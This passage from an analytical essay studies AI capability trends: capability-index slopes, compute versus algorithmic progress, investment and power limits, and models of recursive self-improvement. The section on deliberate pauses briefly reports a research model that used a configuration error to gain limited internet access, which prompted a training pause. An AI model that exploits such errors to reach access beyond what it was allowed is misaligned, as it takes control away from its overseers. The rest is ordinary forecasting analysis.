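| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 150.0 to 174 | about 19 |

The first two windows end with the same model, but their rates of progress differ by more than half. The first includes the step up from ordinary models to reasoning models, and the second starts just after it. Comparing only the second and third rows would suggest that progress sped up by nearly 40%, while comparing the first and third would suggest a slowdown.

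Fitting a line to all the record-holders in a period makes the result depend less on the endpoints. A line through the six records from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14.0 points a year. A line through the eight records from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, rises by 16.7 points a year, an acceleration of 19%. But dropping o1-mini, a single small model, lowers the earlier rate to 11.4 and raises the acceleration to 46%, so the result is weak evidence.

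OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This agrees well with the public ECI scores, which give a rise of 15.8 or 16.7 points a year from the same month, depending on the method. The article makes OpenAI's progress look faster by comparing the 16.4 with Epoch AI's figure of 14, which covers a period that starts almost a year earlier.

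Claude Fable 5.2's score is harder to fit into a steady trend. It is 7 points above GPT-6 Astra's from little more than two months earlier, and a rate of 14 points a year would have added fewer than 3 in that time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, so the jump isn't limited to one company.

Part of the jump from 167 to 174 may come from recalculation, though. All the scores depend on each other, so new results can change an old model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 had 152 points in November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, but 150.0 in the September table, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate. A trend should therefore use scores from a single edition of the index, and this jump combines scores from two.

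### The Mythos jump

The same question had already come up in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that it scored well above the company's previous trend. Anthropic used its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, points out that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

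Anthropic fitted one line to the scores before a break and another to those after it, and tried more than one date for the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends almost entirely on the score of Mythos Preview. That model came only two months after Opus 4.6, so an error of one point in its score changes the slope by about six points a year. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

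Sceptics pointed to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later. It was only 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 came too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development, and it was the weaker model, so its score couldn't be used to judge the trend among the best models.

Later record-holders provide a much better test. Suppose the trend is 14 points a year and a new model appears 6 points above it. The table shows how far above the old trend the best model would be in the following months.

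| Months later | The model only came early | Lasting step, old slope | Slope doubles to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

In the second column, no later model scores higher than this one until the old trend reaches its score, after about five months. The 90% intervals for the newest public scores extend about 3 points either way, so a single later model would rarely settle the question after three months, but several in a row probably would after six.

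The September edition of the public index had no score for Mythos Preview but covered the models that followed. The line fitted to the records up to GPT-5 predicts the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro in April, Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September to within two points. The best public models therefore showed no doubling of the pace in the five months after the announcement. A lasting slope of 67 would have added about 40 points by November, but no rise close to that size occurred.

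Anthropic has seen a smaller but longer-lasting change. According to Globaia, METR later found that the slope of the company's internal index since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier value. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above the old public trend, nearly as far as Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's own trend. If the best models in the spring of 2027 are still 6 points above the public trend, the November increase was a one-time jump. If they are 13 points above it, the slope has probably doubled.

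### When one company catches up

When a company starts behind its competitors, its models can improve faster than the best models overall because they have a gap to close. In Epoch AI's September table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the best model at its release in November 2025. Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 points in June 2026, and ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

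Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points between those two releases, or 23 points a year. The best score from any company rose by 9.4 points, or 17 a year. So a quarter of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, which a company can't keep doing once it leads.

The same problem affects the internal index. When METR added other companies' models, the increase in slope fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. According to Globaia, METR thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth about the best models if Anthropic was behind in 2025. But 1.4 is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, because that would have inflated those models' scores.

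### When released models lag behind internal ones

Companies finish and test models before releasing them, so public scores lag behind capability inside the companies. This delay makes the public curve late, but it distorts the slope only when its length changes. Suppose capability inside the companies grows by 14 points a year. If the delay falls from six months to two over one year, the public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve, and the rate appears to be 18.7 points a year. If the delay instead grows from two months to six, the public sees eight months of progress in twelve, and the rate appears to be 9.3 points a year.

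Mixing internal and released models in one series is even riskier. If the older models are dated by their release and the last one by when it was ready, a constant four-month delay adds 4.7 points to the end of the curve, which is most of a Mythos-sized jump, even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. METR estimated a steeper slope for Anthropic's index than the company itself did, and Globaia explains that this was mainly because METR had included newer, unreleased models. Those models may be the best evidence of a recent acceleration, but a series that includes them has to use internal dates for the older models too.

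### When the benchmarks follow the models

Developers decide which results to publish and have a reason to prefer tests on which their new model does well. They can also train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting but can't stop developers from training for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that companies whose models anyone can download train for these tests more aggressively.

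The choice of benchmarks can change the slope of the trend even if every score is accurate. Suppose models gain 20 points a year in programming and 8 in everything else. A suite that weights the two equally rises by about 14 points a year. If new benchmarks are mostly programming tests and raise the weight of programming to three quarters, the rate approaches 17, although progress hasn't sped up in either area. The method has no built-in protection against this. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

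Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. A model that suddenly succeeds on one of them could then get too high a score until later results correct the estimate.

Anyone who suspects such an effect can recalculate the index without the benchmarks that appeared after the supposed break, or without developers' self-reported scores. It also helps to leave out one field at a time, because a general acceleration should still appear without programming or mathematics. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for work that only a person can judge.

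## Finding out how much of the growth was bought with more computing power

The best ECI score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, but developers have used several times more compute every year to keep it rising. Compute seems to account for somewhat more than half of recent progress. Its growth will probably slow within a few years, which would make the best score rise more slowly.

### Why equal gains need multiplied inputs

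A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as developers use more compute to train it. For a model that predicts text, the usual form is

error = floor + A × compute^(−a)

The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The exponent a sets how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had found 0.154 using different data. With 0.154, ten times as much compute removes 30% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes 90 times as much compute. With 0.093, ten times as much compute removes only 19%, and halving takes about 1,700 times as much.

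Test scores follow a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would therefore score 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

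Each ECI point also multiplies the odds, so exponential growth in compute should produce a straight line on the index. Without that growth, the line bends. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) includes the case of a fixed budget with no efficiency improvements, where total compute grows only linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

### Dividing the growth between compute and algorithms

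Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

Suppose the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that 15-fold growth gives 15 points a year. Then

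points per year = 15 × log(yearly growth in effective compute) / log(15)

| Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 15.0 |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 9.9 |
| 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 7.9 |
| no growth | 3-fold | 3-fold | 6.1 |
| 5-fold | no growth | 5-fold | 8.9 |

Compute accounts for 8.9 of the 15 points, or 59%. If growth in compute fell from 5-fold to 2-fold, the index would still rise in a straight line, but a third more slowly.

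Compute grows partly because chips improve and partly because companies spend more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly gains at 1.5-fold from better chips, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, for a combined 11.25-fold gain in effective compute. Rising investment accounts for 38% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* considers what happens if investment stops growing as a share of the economy. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This scenario matches the 1.4-fold row in the table, where progress continues at about half its present pace.

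Mertens and colleagues attribute a much larger share, 80–90% of the performance of the best models, to training compute. That is probably too high for the industry as a whole, because compute for the top models in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would have given about 14-fold. Their data start below the true frontier, with Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best early model even though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. They also estimate that algorithmic progress shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period. If compute grew 14-fold, it accounted for about 57% of the combined growth.

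### Why the efficiency estimates disagree

Every result in this accounting depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The next table shows what a few rates of improvement would imply if the index now rises by 15 points a year and compute growth drops from 5-fold to 2-fold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of past growth | Points per year after the drop |
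|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70% | 9.0 |
| 3-fold | 59% | 9.9 |
| 6-fold | 47% | 11.0 |
| 60-fold | 28% | 12.6 |

Even a single estimate can be very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, but the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

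Some of the disagreement arises because some studies measure the best models while others measure small models trained with little compute. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a low MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. A small model can learn by imitating a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. Its own training compute then leaves out most of the compute that produced its ability, so an estimate that includes such models overstates how much algorithms have improved.

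Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, left distilled models out and still found rapid gains. Their calculation amounts to

yearly efficiency gain = e^(b/k)

Here b is the ability that models gain each year beyond what extra compute explains, and k is the ability that a model gains when its compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Estimating k from Meta's first LLaMA models gives b = 0.30 and k = 0.18, which implies a 5-fold gain, with a confidence interval of 2- to 10-fold. Using the Llama 2 models gives b = 0.26 and k = 0.20, which implies a gain of about 4-fold, with an interval of 1- to 10-fold. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in k can change the result substantially. If k were 0.15 instead of 0.18 and b stayed at 0.30, the gain would be more than 7-fold.

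Prices give another estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked what it costs to reach a given benchmark score. Better hardware cuts that cost about 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms about 3-fold, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. These figures cover the cost of running models rather than training them, so they needn't match the other estimates, but they include improvements that studies of training miss.

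A gain of about 3-fold seems a reasonable working figure for training. The 60-fold estimate may describe how quickly the computing power needed for some particular ability fell, but it would be risky to assume that the best models benefit equally.

### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

The accounting so far treats compute and algorithms as independent. They may not be, in which case a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured gains from algorithms.

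Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that had earlier been estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, much less than the factor of 21.7 that multiplying their separate gains would suggest.

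They then compared the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a high error level and a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extending both curves to 2023 compute budgets gave the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of training text, which added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. With the remaining improvements, the total gain came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

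If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency of the newest design studied would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. It wouldn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because that advantage stays at about 2-fold at every scale. An efficiency trend therefore means little unless readers know which older algorithm was used for comparison.

These figures give a rough estimate of the risk. If efficiency rises 63% when compute grows 4.1-fold, the same relationship implies a 75% rise for 5-fold growth in compute and only 27% for 2-fold growth. If compute growth slowed from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, a total efficiency gain of 3-fold a year would fall to about 2.2-fold, and the index would slow to about 8 points a year instead of 10.

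The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold advantage depends on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. The experiments make it likely that some efficiency gains need scale, but they don't show how many.

### The wall of 2024

In late 2024, journalists claimed that new models trained on much more compute had improved less than their developers had hoped. Many commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall. People were making two claims: that larger training runs on text were giving disappointing returns, and that AI progress as a whole was about to slow.

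The first claim was at least partly right. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, also judged that this initial phase, called pre-training, had stalled as a source of progress. But under a scaling law, each further tenfold increase in computing power removes less error than the one before, so diminishing returns don't show that the law has failed.

The second claim turned out to be wrong. OpenAI had already released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than a bigger pre-training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the pre-training compute would have. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that equals about ten months of progress. The best ECI score rose by nearly 13 points in the second half of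 2024 and has kept rising since.

A limit on one way of using compute isn't necessarily a limit on AI progress. In 2024, someone judging the claim that AI had hit a wall should have asked whether developers had another use for compute on which they had spent little so far. They had reinforcement learning, but that doesn't mean they will find another use when it becomes expensive too.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

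Ord argues that the way around the wall took little computing power only because it started from almost none. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reasoning at run time raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

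Developers could afford increases like that while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. The table shows how each tenfold increase changes the total cost.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| equal | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
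| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The developer xAI suggested that it had reached the "equal" row in July 2025 with Grok 4. Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would require five years of the world's electricity and five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing one.

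Longer reasoning also gives better answers, but the company pays for it every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" because he thought one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning were still affordable. He also warned that METR's time horizon might keep rising even then, because it is measured with little regard to cost.

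Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reasoning models are expensive to run at first but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to solve about 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. If they fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 at first costs $500 two years later.

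The reply also questions Ord's figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. In another experiment, though at a much smaller scale, a better training method gave more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope would cut the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that running costs have risen partly because models are doing longer tasks, for which people would charge more too. In another post, it estimates that models working at their 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.

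Ord is right that reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the rest of training, so part of the progress since 2024 was probably a one-off gain. But his estimates depend on the methods behind o1 staying about as inefficient as they were, which seems unlikely now that developers have a strong reason to improve them. A moderate slowdown from 2027 fits his argument better than a halt. It is too early to test his prediction of a slowdown, because he expected little slowing in 2026.

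### How long the inputs can keep growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the company uses most of the world's chips. If the two largest developers start with 20% of the total and their compute keeps growing 4-fold a year while the world's grows 3-fold, they will use about 80% within five years.

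To keep growing 4-fold after that, they would need investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Epoch AI expects this investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow this fast only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

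Investors are already nervous. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, whose capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 while their operating cash flow rose 29% to $542.9 billion. If both kept growing at those rates for another year, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow by more than $410 billion in the first nine months of 2027.

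Bank of America expects spending to grow in 2027, but not to double again. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) gives the bank's 2027 estimate as up to $1,163 billion, compared with plans of about $745 billion in 2026 for the four largest spenders. That is 56% growth, or about 39% if the bank's total also includes Oracle. Chips give roughly 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so purchases of computing power would grow 1.8- to 2-fold. The 2-fold row in the first table is therefore close to what the bank's forecast implies for the industry, though the leading developers' computing power could grow faster if they took a larger share of the total.

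Revenue growth is the main reason to expect the slowdown to come later. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Growth like that would pay for a lot of chips, but $40 billion is small compared with $1 trillion of investment.

When chip and memory prices rise, spending grows faster than computing power. A company that doubles its budget while prices rise 30% gets only about 1.5 times as many chips. The Chinese news article *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* (许超, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by $20 billion, mainly because memory had become more expensive, and that Microsoft expected higher chip prices to add $25 billion to its costs. Samsung expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026).

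Developers also must divide their chips between training models and serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If paying customers take up a larger share of the chips, growth in training compute can slow even while total compute keeps growing.

**Electricity.** The capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Three more years of tripling would bring it to about 51 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of average electricity use in the United States. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double digits" for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. Compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

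**Training text.** Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Compute depends on the product of the two, so the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that training runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030 if the growth trend held. That would require about 55 times as much text. In an essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), Vladimir Nesov expects natural text to run out around 2027–2029 and compute growth to become three to four times slower in the same period. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text where a computer can check the answers, so a text shortage would probably affect other subjects more.

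### What a deliberate pause does to the curve

Companies can also slow capability growth deliberately by pausing training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

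At a growth rate of 14 index points a year, losing 11 days reduces the gain by 0.4 points. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the same delay makes it about 6% shorter than it would have been. Both effects are far too small to detect in a single model's scores. Even a three-month pause reduces the gain by only 3.5 points, about as much as the uncertainty in a new model's score, and researchers can prepare improvements while training is stopped.

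Repeated pauses make the curve less steep, while a single pause only delays it. If a company stopped for 11 days every quarter, it would lose 12% of the year and its rate would fall from 14 points to about 12.3.

A government could slow progress for longer by limiting the compute that developers may use for training, but better algorithms would gradually undo the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after about four years developers can reach the same capability with a hundredth of the original compute. For this reason, *The Closing Window* predicts that compute limits will eventually become infeasible if algorithms keep improving.

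### What each kind of slowdown would look like

| Cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Companies stop raising their spending | Chip purchases flatten first. The best scores then rise more slowly at all large developers, while the cost of any fixed score keeps falling. |
| Chips, memory or power run short | Spending grows much faster than installed compute, and renting a chip gets more expensive. |
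| Algorithms improve more slowly | Compute keeps growing, but the compute needed for a fixed score stops falling. |
| Reinforcement learning becomes too expensive | Scores still rise when models reason for longer, but hardly at all when the length of reasoning stays the same. |
| Training text runs out | Large models do worse than the scaling law for smaller ones predicts, mainly in subjects without automatic checks. |
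| One developer pauses | Its releases stop for a while and then continue at about the same slope. Its competitors' scores keep rising. |
| AI reaches a real ceiling | All developers stall at a similar level on tests that still have harder questions, although effective compute keeps growing. |

Several of these causes can occur together, and a chart of scores against dates can't separate them. A chart of scores against training compute can help. If new models stay on the old trend line but are closer together along it, compute growth has slowed. If they fall below the line, each extra unit of compute raises scores by less than before.

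That chart has become hard to draw because Epoch AI has only limited data on the training compute of leading companies' models since early 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running models. These estimates can show whether growth in a company's total compute has slowed, but not how much compute went into any one model.

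## Working out when self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Even if growth in computing power slows, AI progress could speed up once AI systems do the research that improves their own software. This depends mainly on how quickly that research gets harder. Progress accelerates, even on a fixed stock of chips, if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency, and it fades if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and most of them leave out the computing power that experiments need, a constraint that makes acceleration harder.

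### From Good's machine to Bostrom's ratio

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that Good's argument needs more than a machine that can design better machines. The key additional premise, which he called a proportionality thesis, is roughly that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can build a successor that is 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence eventually passes any given level. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

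Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the premise into a question about returns, or how much a system gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Part of his evidence was that human brains became far more capable over a few million years, with no sign that each improvement took much more natural selection than the last. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because natural selection produces improvements in a very different way from AI researchers.

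Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, expressed the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once AI does most of this work, optimisation power rises with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows linearly, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster than exponentially. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is useful for organising the argument but can't settle it, because intelligence has no unit and nobody has measured recalcitrance separately from the rate of improvement.

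### A condition that data can test

Economists make the question measurable by replacing intelligence with software efficiency, A, which is how much useful work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to research. It gives the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

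Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the research done each month is proportional to A:

dR/dt = cA = cR^r

This is the growth equation from the first section, with r as the exponent. Each doubling of R requires twice as much research as the one before, but AI does that research 2^r times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. With r = 1.5 that factor is 0.71 and progress accelerates. With r = 1 it is 1 and every doubling takes the same time, and with r = 0.7 it is 1.23 and progress fades.

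Software efficiency doubles on a slightly different schedule. One doubling of effort produces r doublings of efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the last. The threshold is still r = 1. The table is based on the assumption that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling of effort, relative to the last | Time for each doubling of efficiency, relative to the last | Months to a thousandfold gain in efficiency | Months until efficiency is infinite |
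|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 53 | never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with AI systems that write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. Research then gets harder in both the fading and the accelerating case, so each doubling takes more papers than the last. In the fading case, where r is about 0.63, the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the 6 papers and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so each doubling takes longer even though the number of AIs keeps growing.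 In the accelerating case, where r is about 1.7, the second doubling takes only 3 papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half, compared with two months for the first doubling. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

### Why a fading loop can still be fast

If r is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it could still jump to a much faster pace when AI takes over the research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Eth and Davidson estimate that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. They also estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers, and guess that it could double every month or two with this many AI copies doing the research.

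If the doubling time fell to one month and r was 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with how fast the best systems improve today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

The jump could be smaller at first. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Whatever the size of the jump, a chart of capability would bend upwards when AI took over the research, even if r was below 1, so only the later doublings would show whether r was above or below 1.

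### Estimating r from past research

Until now people have done nearly all AI research, so their record provides the estimates. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, then

r = log(yearly growth in efficiency) / log(yearly growth in research effort)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies grows 2.36-fold. Dividing the natural logarithms of these growth factors gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

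*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, surveys more careful methods, which fit a model of research to a field's history instead of dividing two averages. Eth and Davidson drew on Epoch AI's estimates of this kind. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later made their own estimate for a model of how large a software explosion could be, and in 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for language models and computer vision.

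| Field | Estimate from | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | Epoch AI | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
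| Solvers for logic problems | Epoch AI | 3.5 | – |

Most central estimates are above 1, which makes acceleration plausible, but several ranges include 1 and all the estimates rest on poor data. The number of researchers in a field is a crude measure of effort. The efficiency of running models determines how many AI researchers the available chips can support, but there is less data on it than on the efficiency of training.

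Small changes in the inputs can move r across the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.6 when research effort doubles annually and exactly 1 when effort also triples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of two- to threefold annual growth in staff at leading companies, and of up to tenfold annual growth in efficiency. With tenfold growth in efficiency, r would be above 2 even if effort tripled.

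### When experiments need computing power

So far, research effort has meant only thinking. Researchers also have to test their ideas, and in AI that takes chips. A simple way to include this is to give labour and computing power equal importance:

research per month = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If compute is fixed, quadrupling AI labour only doubles the pace of research. The research done each month is proportional to A^0.5, or R^(r/2), so each doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r/2) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, this factor rises from 0.71 to 1.19, and progress fades instead of accelerating. Acceleration requires r to be above 1 divided by the exponent on labour. That threshold is 2 here, and would be 1.43 if the exponent were 0.7.

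Counting compute as an input also lowers the estimate of r. Suppose staff grows 2.4-fold a year and research compute grows 3.3-fold, the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues report for the world's AI chips. If the two inputs are weighted equally, research effort grows 2.8-fold a year. If efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.06, just over half the value needed for acceleration. To reach that value, efficiency would have to grow about eightfold a year, a rate near the top of the published estimates.

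Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same equal weights to calculate the labour uplift that a faster pace requires. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress requires a fourfold labour uplift, and tripling it requires a ninefold one. A fixed uplift sustains the new pace only briefly, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing.

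### Can more thinking replace experiments?

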